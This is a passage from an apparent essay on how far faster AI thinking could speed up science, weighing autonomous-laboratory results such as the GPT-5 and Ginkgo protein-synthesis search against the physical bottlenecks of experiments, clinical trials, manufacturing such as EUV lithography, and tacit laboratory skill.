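| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 63 | 63 |

A laboratory with money can thus spend it to save time. Intelligence helps only if it narrows the range before testing begins, and each time it halves the range, the six-round plan needs one fewer test.

Real searches are messier but can be nearly as short. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language models run an automated system that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. In 18 experiments, the models produced highly crystalline films and found that crystals form abruptly above a threshold temperature and grow best in a narrow range of 650 to 690 °C. A far more intelligent system would still have needed at least one experiment, so it could have saved at most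 17.

Running tests in parallel also requires knowing in advance which ones are worth running. Google has been developing an AI agent that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. In one search for molecules that bind the muscle protein myoglobin, the agent concluded that it had found a better one. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that control tests then showed the molecule did not really recognise the target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A more careful planner would have included the controls from the start and might have saved a round. But it would still have needed test results to learn that the design rules were wrong, unless it already understood the protein better than the agent did.

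### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the largest public test of a language model in charge of a laboratory. They used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to make a protein more cheaply. Biologists usually make proteins in living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they instead break bacteria open and mix the extract with salts, sugars, other chemicals and DNA for the desired protein. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out. Pooling candidates doesn't help, because each one is already a mixture.

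In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates of tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with each mixture in four wells. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

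| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no experimental data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a rival group's paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A different way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

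The six rounds took six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which a Northwestern University group published in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, 480 of which GPT-5 designed.

Some of the success must be due to good choices. Twenty ingredients, with only three possible amounts of each, would give about 3.5 billion recipes, and the laboratory tried roughly 1/100,000 as many. Before it had seen the Northwestern paper, GPT-5 also suggested several ingredients, including ribose and potassium phosphate, that turned out to be critical to the Northwestern recipe.

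But the laboratory also ran an enormous number of tests. Testing the mixtures on GPT-5's plates one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years. Smith and colleagues credit "scale and speed", and do not report how well a standard optimisation program, or random mixtures, would have done with the same number of plates. They tried different ways of picking the most promising designs. Another language model scored GPT-5's designs for the first three rounds, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

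The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out, this makes it hard to say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5.

GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the 40% cost reduction. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed cell extract at 25% of every well, compared with 30% in the Northwestern recipe, and used about two-fifths less DNA. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the Northwestern recipe's cost. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and that using less extract and DNA accounts for roughly five-sixths of that fall.

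The rest of the saving came from a 27% higher yield. GPT-5's mixtures were presumably responsible for much of the increase, since they had to produce more protein from less extract. But Smith and colleagues used Northwestern's published yield for the old recipe, so the comparison is between two laboratories with different batches of extract. The project is therefore good evidence that a language model can run a large search, but weak evidence that it can succeed with a small one.

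The GPT-5 study also shows that quick, rough tests can mislead. The 40% saving applies to reactions that staff prepared by hand in two-millilitre tubes, but GPT-5 did most of its searching in the tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe had the same yield in tubes but 0.72 in the wells, though that figure varied a lot between repeats. A laboratory that looked only at the yield in the wells might have rejected its cheapest recipe.

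A recipe that works for one protein won't necessarily work for another. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced enough of six to detect with a common laboratory method, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the saving for only one protein and one production system.

### Success at the first attempt

In the scenario Kelly quotes, the proteins that the AI orders by email have to work the first time. A Google project from August 2026 came closer to this than GPT-5's search did. It aimed to grow three semiconductors (molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide) in sheets one molecular layer thick. Co-Scientist, using Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model, took minutes to adapt the growing recipes to the available equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*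 (Schmidgall, 2026) reports that all three materials grew at the first attempt.

Researchers had been growing single layers of these materials in furnaces for more than a decade and had published many recipes. Laboratories still often need several attempts to adapt a known recipe to a new furnace, so the result does save experiments. It resembles Co-Scientist's success with Penadés's bacteria, where most of the answer had already been published.

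The same project included a less familiar problem. Making MXenes, a family of layered materials, usually involves hazardous etching, and Co-Scientist looked for a safer route using a partly automated furnace. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it took 25 rounds of human feedback to get a layered material similar to the target. There may have been fewer furnace runs, since a round of feedback doesn't always require a new experiment. Even then, the researchers had not confirmed that the atoms were in the right places. This is only one project, but the contrast is what we would expect if first-time success depends on earlier results for similar materials.

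Co-Scientist also used a small number of images to predict how colonies of genetically engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. Its predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. Predicting results between experiments in this way can save a laboratory from testing most of the doses in a series, though not the first few.

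Choosing drugs is a harder test of guessing, because most candidates fail. In the liver-scarring study described earlier, two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Gary Peltz's two did. Peltz chose his because they featured prominently in the literature on the disease, according to Google DeepMind (2026). This method is sensible, but it favours ideas that others have already explored.

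Chance could explain the result. If two of the five drugs work and Co-Scientist picked three at random, it would pick both working drugs 30% of the time. The two successes were also not independent, because both drugs act on the chemical switches that control which genes a cell uses. If that mechanism matters in scarring, one good idea could account for both.

The full study makes the result more impressive. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reports tests of 25 drugs on tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Five significantly reduced scarring, including three already known to do so and two that Co-Scientist had suggested. How much more impressive this makes the result depends on why the team chose the remaining drugs, because some may never have been serious candidates.

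One of the two is vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, reports that the drug reduced a scarring-related change in DNA packaging by 91% and helped liver cells regenerate. Researchers can't pool patients the way they pool molecules, so a better shortlist could save a lot of testing if it holds up. But tissue in a dish is still a quick substitute for a patient's liver, and it may mislead in the same way as the small wells did.

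### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments that software designs or requests. A well-known early example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software picks a target compound and proposes a recipe, and robots mix and heat the powders. An X-ray instrument then examines the product, and the software revises the recipe if necessary. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 of 58 compounds that they believed to be new in 17 days of operation.

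In 2024 the chemists Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The A-Lab team had predicted compounds in which different metals occupy fixed positions in the crystal. The critics thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known version in which the metals are scattered among those positions at random. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis was not good enough to tell them apart.

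The measurements were almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so they supplied very little information about which was true. The robots had chosen and run their experiments quickly, but misreading a result can waste the time saved. An AI with better judgement might have noticed the problem in the same data, as the human critics did, though in some cases it would have needed a different measurement.

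By 2026 automated laboratories could make films of gallium oxide and lithium cobalt oxide as well as heat powders, but they were still specialised. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026) reviews the use of AI in ARPES, a technique for measuring the electrons in crystals. It calls it an important challenge to extend systems like the A-Lab to the high-quality single crystals, films and clean surfaces that ARPES requires.

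People also still have to step in, most of all when the task changes. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that measures the electrical behaviour of very thin semiconductors at low temperatures. It can carry out many steps over many days without help, and a separate safety system keeps it from damaging the samples or the cooling equipment. But for each new type of device, human experts have to help write the instructions the agent follows. They break the experiment into narrow questions, with a numerical test for whether each step has succeeded.

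Google's myoglobin project guards against simpler accidents. Its software keeps an up-to-date model of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before every command, it checks that the robot will not hit anything or try to draw liquid from an empty well. Researchers still review the molecules, check the plans and watch the robots, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

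In the GPT-5 project, only two of the model's 480 plates had fundamental flaws. On one of them, a unit-conversion error had left only two sugars in the wells. Practical problems took more human work than the model's mistakes did. At first, results for identical mixtures on the same plate often varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand, diluted some and reformulated others that were forming solid particles. That brought the typical variation down to 17%. Staff also wrote all the robots' programs, bought the new ingredients, improved the cell extract, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Some of this work relied on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

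The materials can be cheap. The wells in the GPT-5 project held about three litres of liquid in total, which would have cost roughly $5,000 at the price of the Northwestern recipe. That figure excludes plates and other disposables, staff and robots. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, not personnel, dominate the cost of experiments in such laboratories, but they are describing the cost of running a laboratory that already exists.

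Building an automated laboratory takes far more capital than renting time in one. Google DeepMind describes these laboratories as expensive, early in development and suited to only some fields. It also warns that AI is producing hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. An AI with little money would do better to rent laboratory time, as long as the owner agreed to run its experiments.

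## How much does waiting slow research once thinking is fast?

GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe took six months, but the reactions took only about five days in total, in six rounds of about 20 hours each. The rest of the time went to the work around the reactions. A model that thought a thousand times as fast would not by itself have made the search much shorter.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. He was writing about computers with several processors, but the rule applies to any job made up of steps. If one part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

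speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if *s* is infinite, the whole job gets only 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies this to research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. (The 5% leaves out other thinking, such as designing the experiments and interpreting the results.)

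Suppose a project takes ten years, of which 40% is thinking and 60% is waiting for experiments. Instant thinking leaves six years, so the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. But say those six years consist of twelve six-month experiments run one after another. An AI that needs half as many experiments cuts the six years to three. If it can also run three at a time, the six experiments take two rounds, and the project takes one year instead of ten.

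The dispute is about how far an AI could shorten the waiting, not about the law itself, which is arithmetic. People who cite the law against rapid progress usually assume that the waiting stays as long as it was. In the example, the time an AI could save depends on which experiments need the results of others. If four of the six have to follow one another, the project takes two years, however many laboratories the AI can use. Running three experiments at a time also requires three sets of equipment.

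A fast thinker can keep working while an experiment runs, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to their book. They imagine a civilisation of brilliant people running at 10,000 times our speed, who would notice that waiting was the bottleneck and work on reducing it. A six-month experiment would give them 5,000 years to think about the next one. How much those years would help depends on how much they could learn from the existing data.

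### Eleven months for a vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a useful case because designing it took almost no time. It delivers mRNA, a molecule carrying instructions for making a protein, so that the body makes a piece of the virus and learns to recognise it. The early dates come from Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020), the dates of the later trials from *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* and *From Bench to the Clinic*, and the date of authorisation from *Shooting at a Moving Target*.

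| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| 24 February | The batch ships after testing |
| 16 March | The first of 45 volunteers gets an injection |
| May | A second trial starts, comparing doses |
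| Late July | The final trial starts |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use |

Designing the vaccine took two days and the remaining steps took 340, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days.

Biological processes took up some of the 340 days. Each volunteer in the final trial had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, to give the immune system time to respond. That makes six weeks per person. The first trial had the same gap between injections, and the final trial had to wait for its results, so biology accounts for roughly three of the eleven months. The researchers might have been able to shorten the gap, but not to a few hours.

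Waiting for enough volunteers to catch the virus took up most of the autumn, because the researchers did not infect anyone on purpose. Of the 30,420 people in the trial, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. The trial had to be so large because only about 1.2% of the placebo group fell ill, and a milder epidemic would have made it slower. The researchers also followed the volunteers for a median of two months to look for side effects. Recruiting, waiting for cases, watching for side effects and regulatory review overlapped, and together they added a little over three months to the six weeks of biology.

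Most of the other months went to making and testing the first batch, and to preparing each new trial after the previous one. Better planning might have shortened these steps.

Money saved time elsewhere in vaccine development. A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to *Vaccine Development* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how vaccine companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and did some animal studies alongside human trials. They also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and in some cases the government bore the financial risk. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

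Early manufacturing saved the months that companies would otherwise have spent starting production after the December authorisation, but it did not bring the authorisation forward. By 31 January 2021 the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses. But production was behind the government's target, and manufacturers were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

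The vaccine's design never changed, which gives the strong position some support. The trials helped Moderna choose a dose and showed that the vaccine worked, but regulators authorised the same sequence Moderna had on 13 January. A mind that was sure of it in January could have started mass production then. The people involved were not sure, and the government backed six vaccines using several technologies. The two-day design also owed a lot to earlier experiments. Moderna had already brought nine other vaccines against infectious diseases to human trials, in which more than 1,400 people had taken part.

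Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. Two months from the first injection in March would have given the early volunteers time to get both doses and develop antibodies, with less than three weeks to spare. That was too short to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, so regulators would have had to accept antibodies as a sign of protection.

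The Human Genome Project involved much less biological waiting. Laboratories can cut DNA into fragments and read them in any order, so a project with twice as many machines can read about twice as much in a month. This allowed most of the mapping to take place in the last two of the project's 13 years. The first plan already assumed that sequencing would become much cheaper, so finishing two years early understates the improvement. Heavy spending and new methods both shortened the work, but their effects are hard to separate because the project had to buy the machines that used the new methods. Better engineers might have had those machines ready years earlier, but it is much harder to see how they could have shortened the immune system's six weeks.

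### Would better drugs have faster trials?

Ruxandra Teslo argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that regulation and clinical trials will limit medicine more than ever as AI improves. Trials now take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Teslo, a geneticist by training, co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster and more informative trials.

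Part of the evidence is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), which the biotechnologist Jack Scannell described in 2012. After inflation, the cost of bringing a new drug to market has roughly doubled every nine years since the 1950s (Teslo, *Clinic-in-the-Loop*). Scientific tools improved enormously over the same period, so better science evidently did not make drugs cheaper. But regulators also became stricter, and new drugs have to compete with the good ones that already exist. Teslo also notes that the trend seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work.

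In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But even a trial of a drug that is certain to work lasts as long as it takes to recruit patients and see what happens to them.

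Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and their response to a drug predicts patients' responses so well that 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

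This is strong evidence that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. But the argument in Amodei's 2024 essay is about how well drugs work. He writes that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work or work ambiguously. The average cancer drug, for instance, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. Even if a drug is very likely to have a small effect, proving that effect takes a large trial.

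Statisticians have a standard formula for how many events, such as fractures, a trial has to observe. For two equal groups, a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect,

events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. Suppose a trial has 12,000 people, and 1% of the untreated ones have a fracture each year:

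| Drug reduces fractures by | Fractures needed | Time to observe them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | 33 years |
| 30% | 330 | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 90 | 1 year |
| 80% | 16 | under 3 months |

So Amodei is right that much stronger drugs would need much less waiting for statistics. But the calculation assumes that the drug works from the first day, and a real one might need many months to strengthen bone. A stronger effect also does not make side effects appear sooner. About 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine in its final trial, so a side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would most likely not have appeared in any of them.

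Researchers can also save time by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as bone density, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and predicts it. Teslo reports that regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. AI could help find new surrogates. But getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis took 12 years, and Teslo blames data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque approval process. Most of the relevant trials had already taken place, so an AI could have analysed the data in an afternoon if the companies had shared it.

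Rules cause some of the other delays. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and researchers then notify the regulator. An American trial usually also needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian trials start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

Teslo also objects to treating trials only as a final test of finished drugs, because researchers learn from the failures. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, alter them to recognise cancer and put them back. The first versions killed cancer cells in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Small studies in the 2000s, usually with fewer than ten patients each, showed that the cells found the cancer but did not last long. Immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal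 to keep working. The first design supplied only one, so researchers added the second. In a leukaemia patient described in a 2011 study, a very small dose of the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold. In the trial that led to the first approval, in 2017, 82% of patients went into complete remission.

A superhuman AI would probably have needed fewer rounds of trials, but there is no good reason to think it would have needed none. The need for the second signal had already been published, so the AI might have included it from the start, which could have prevented a generation of failed treatments. But the designers of the improved cells had several possible second signals to choose from, and they called the strength of the response "unexpected".

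Amodei expects something similar. He allows about a year for each drug and "a few tries", and hopes that better animal and cell models will reduce the number of tries. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 also depends on researchers working in parallel, which he thinks is possible because most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a related objection to Amdahl, that people who get a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If researchers start testing a thousand drugs together, each still takes seven years, but all thousand finish at about the same time.

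Those thousand drugs would cost more than a billion dollars each, or over a trillion dollars in total. Working in parallel also doesn't help someone who needs one particular result soon.

### Proofs, programs and laboratories

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to get better. Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day. An AI can also correct its own mathematics entirely on a computer. In Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, one program writes proofs and another checks them for flaws and sends them back for revision. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and Aletheia solved six within the week allowed.

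Even in mathematics, people can become the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, told Google DeepMind that he expects "proof indigestion" as AI finds results faster than people can review them. But a computer can certify a proof that nobody understands, which is enough if the goal is to know that the theorem is true.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered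 by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields can test their ideas entirely on a computer. In a physical field, checking an AI's prediction often means doing the experiment. Scientists in the life and health sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking.

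These figures fit Amdahl's law but are weak evidence about how much experiments limit science. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent AI users. The answers are also scientists' own impressions of two years of work. "Downstream" includes more than laboratory work, and only about a quarter of participants placed their bottleneck in physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

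The growing backlog is also hard to interpret because Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. An AI that produces twenty plausible ideas lengthens the queue, but a better one might produce only two and explain why the other eighteen would fail, keeping the queue shorter without anyone running an experiment.

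Work without physical experiments can have bottlenecks too. Suppose AI lets developers write code 2.8 times as fast, but writing code is only 36% of the work of releasing a program. The rest is deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting it ready for users. If the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives only a 30% increase in releases. Codreanu also told Gamble that computational fields still need computing power, good data and money for large simulations.

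Waiting doesn't explain the whole difference between mathematics and biology. Computers can check proofs and much code automatically, which speeds up the work and also makes it easier to train AI to do it. Developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the correct answers, but they can't do that with the effects of a drug on patients. Today's AI may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology for reasons unrelated to how long experiments take, and a future system might be equally good at both.

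Scientists also mostly use today's systems for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

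Amodei describes a different use of AI, a "virtual biologist" that runs the whole research process and invents new ways to measure things. Surveys of scientists who use AI to read papers and write code cannot show how much waiting such a system would remove. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that animal experiments are much harder to automate than chemistry. Until that changes, even a much better virtual biologist would need people to carry out many of its experiments.

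## Can thought supply tools, materials and practical skill?

An AI that needs people to carry out its experiments can plan them but can't run them itself. Building things raises the same problem on a larger scale. A correct design is information and costs almost nothing to copy, but making the object takes materials, machines and people who know how to work with them. Those machines also have to be made, using other machines.

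The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is famous mainly for its physicists. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down what it spent up to the end of 1945:

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly production plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (production plant) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (design laboratory) | 74 | 4% |
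| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and smaller plants | 64 | 3% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the project spent about 80% of its money on the plants that made the bombs' nuclear material. Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. If all the design and research had been free, the project would have cost 8% less. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

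Better thinking might have saved money on the plants too. The project pursued several production methods at once because its leaders did not know which would work in time. If perfect foresight had let them skip half the spending on plants, the total cost would have fallen from $1.9 billion to about $1.1 billion, and plants would still have made up two-thirds of that smaller total.

Wellerstein thinks Germany never got close to a bomb because it never turned its laboratory knowledge into an industrial programme. Its scientists made several mistakes, but their understanding was close to correct. A superhuman physicist in Berlin could have corrected those mistakes, but Germany would still have lacked the industrial plants needed to make a bomb.

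Money also can't always buy equipment immediately. Peter Solem, a reader of Wellerstein's blog, remarked that all the world's central banks together could not have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941. People first had to build the means of making it, which took years.

### Three decades for one machine

Chipmaking is a civilian example. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to that of X-rays. The Dutch company ASML makes the only commercial EUV machines, and the newest cost $400 million each, according to Reuters' *ASML Unveils Ultra-Efficient EUV Chipmaking Lithography Tools* (2026).

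EUV lithography took more than 30 years to get from the first images to a product on sale. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML. ASML began its own programme in 1997, shipped two prototypes in 2006 and delivered a pre-production machine in 2010. The first product containing chips made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's programme, admitted that he had once forecast volume production for 2006. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

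A better mind could have saved some of those years by recognising sooner that the idea was worth funding. Kinoshita's colleagues were highly sceptical in 1986, and an American audience received a similar proposal from Andrew Hawryluk so badly that he vowed never to talk about EUV again.

The later delays look harder to avoid by thinking. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the process has to take place in a vacuum, and engineers had to find materials that would not give off gas and contaminate it. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun. The engineers needed 250 watts, enough to process 125 silicon wafers an hour, and reached it only after many setbacks, though some early success had made them think the light source might be easier than they had expected.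 A superhuman physicist might have predicted more of those setbacks, but somebody would still have had to build a source and measure its output.

Even the 2010 machine was nine years from its first commercial product. The light source was still too weak, and chipmakers had to adapt their masks (the templates for the circuits), their light-sensitive coatings and their design software. A change to one affected the others, so the companies had to keep revising them.

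The newest generation of EUV machines, called High NA, uses optics that print finer details. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use it in volume production in 2025. Intel was doing so for some of its processors by July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026) reports that two months later ten of these machines were running at four customers. Samsung plans to use them in volume from 2028 and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from 2030, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). TSMC held back because it doubted that the productivity gain justified the price, so part of this delay is a business decision.

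Someone who stole the complete plans for an EUV machine would still need specialised suppliers to build one. The German firms ZEISS and TRUMPF make the mirrors and lasers respectively, each with its own specialised equipment. ASML, which builds the machines, had 5,100 suppliers across all its products in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. When ASML wanted to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, it had to hire people and build cleanrooms, but its head of EUV production told Hofman that the main difficulty was getting the suppliers to expand as well.

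An AI might find a different way to make fast chips. ASML considered electron beams and ion beams before it made what it called an "educated bet" on EUV. But a different method would need its own machines, and it would start without the suppliers EUV now has.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. Journals had published good information about how to build one, but Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. People who relied on the articles built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. Talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help either.

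One of the problems was the length of a wire. The laser needs a sudden burst of current from a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge, and a long wire slows the burst down. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the laser's top electrode, and they built the same frame for their own lasers. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so someone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

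Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulas or diagrams. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters here because nobody had written down that the wire must be short, although it takes only one sentence to say and a good electrical engineer could have worked it out from the physics. A superhuman reader of the same articles would probably have done so too. At worst, it would have listed the wire among a few likely causes and told somebody to try a shorter one.

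Collins's other well-known case is less encouraging for such a reader. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and reported extremely good results. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat the measurement. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. A group from Glasgow succeeded only after its members had visited Moscow and one of the Moscow physicists had visited Glasgow. As a small remedy, Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts an experiment took and how hard it remained after many successes. An AI that read such reports would at least know which published results were likely to be hard to repeat.

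Language models have read far more protocols than any person, so they might supply the missing advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to complete a series of standard biology tasks on their own. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference.

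So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In an assessment published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 that surprised most experts, and warns that it may understate how much the models could help people who had learned to use them well. Models have improved a lot since then. The trial also tested whether a model can instruct a beginner, which depends on the beginner's manual skill as well as the model's knowledge.

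Running the trial also took practical skill. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR author thinks the main obstacle to more such trials is not money but finding people who can organise them.

### Skills in a file

If an AI can control a robot, it may be able to learn laboratory skills by practice and store them as text and code. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 cameras, ordinary laboratory instruments and a single robot arm with a gripper. The model wrote its own programs for tasks such as pouring, heating and measuring. After each run, it selected information to save for the next, which started in a fresh session with access only to the saved files.

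One task was to divide water equally between two dishes. The arm kept pouring too much because some water was still on its way when the program sent the stop command. On the third run the model measured this excess at about 0.8 grams and saved a rule to stop that much earlier. The next two runs hit the target in both dishes, after none of the first three had. People also learn to stop pouring slightly early, but most could not say by how many grams.

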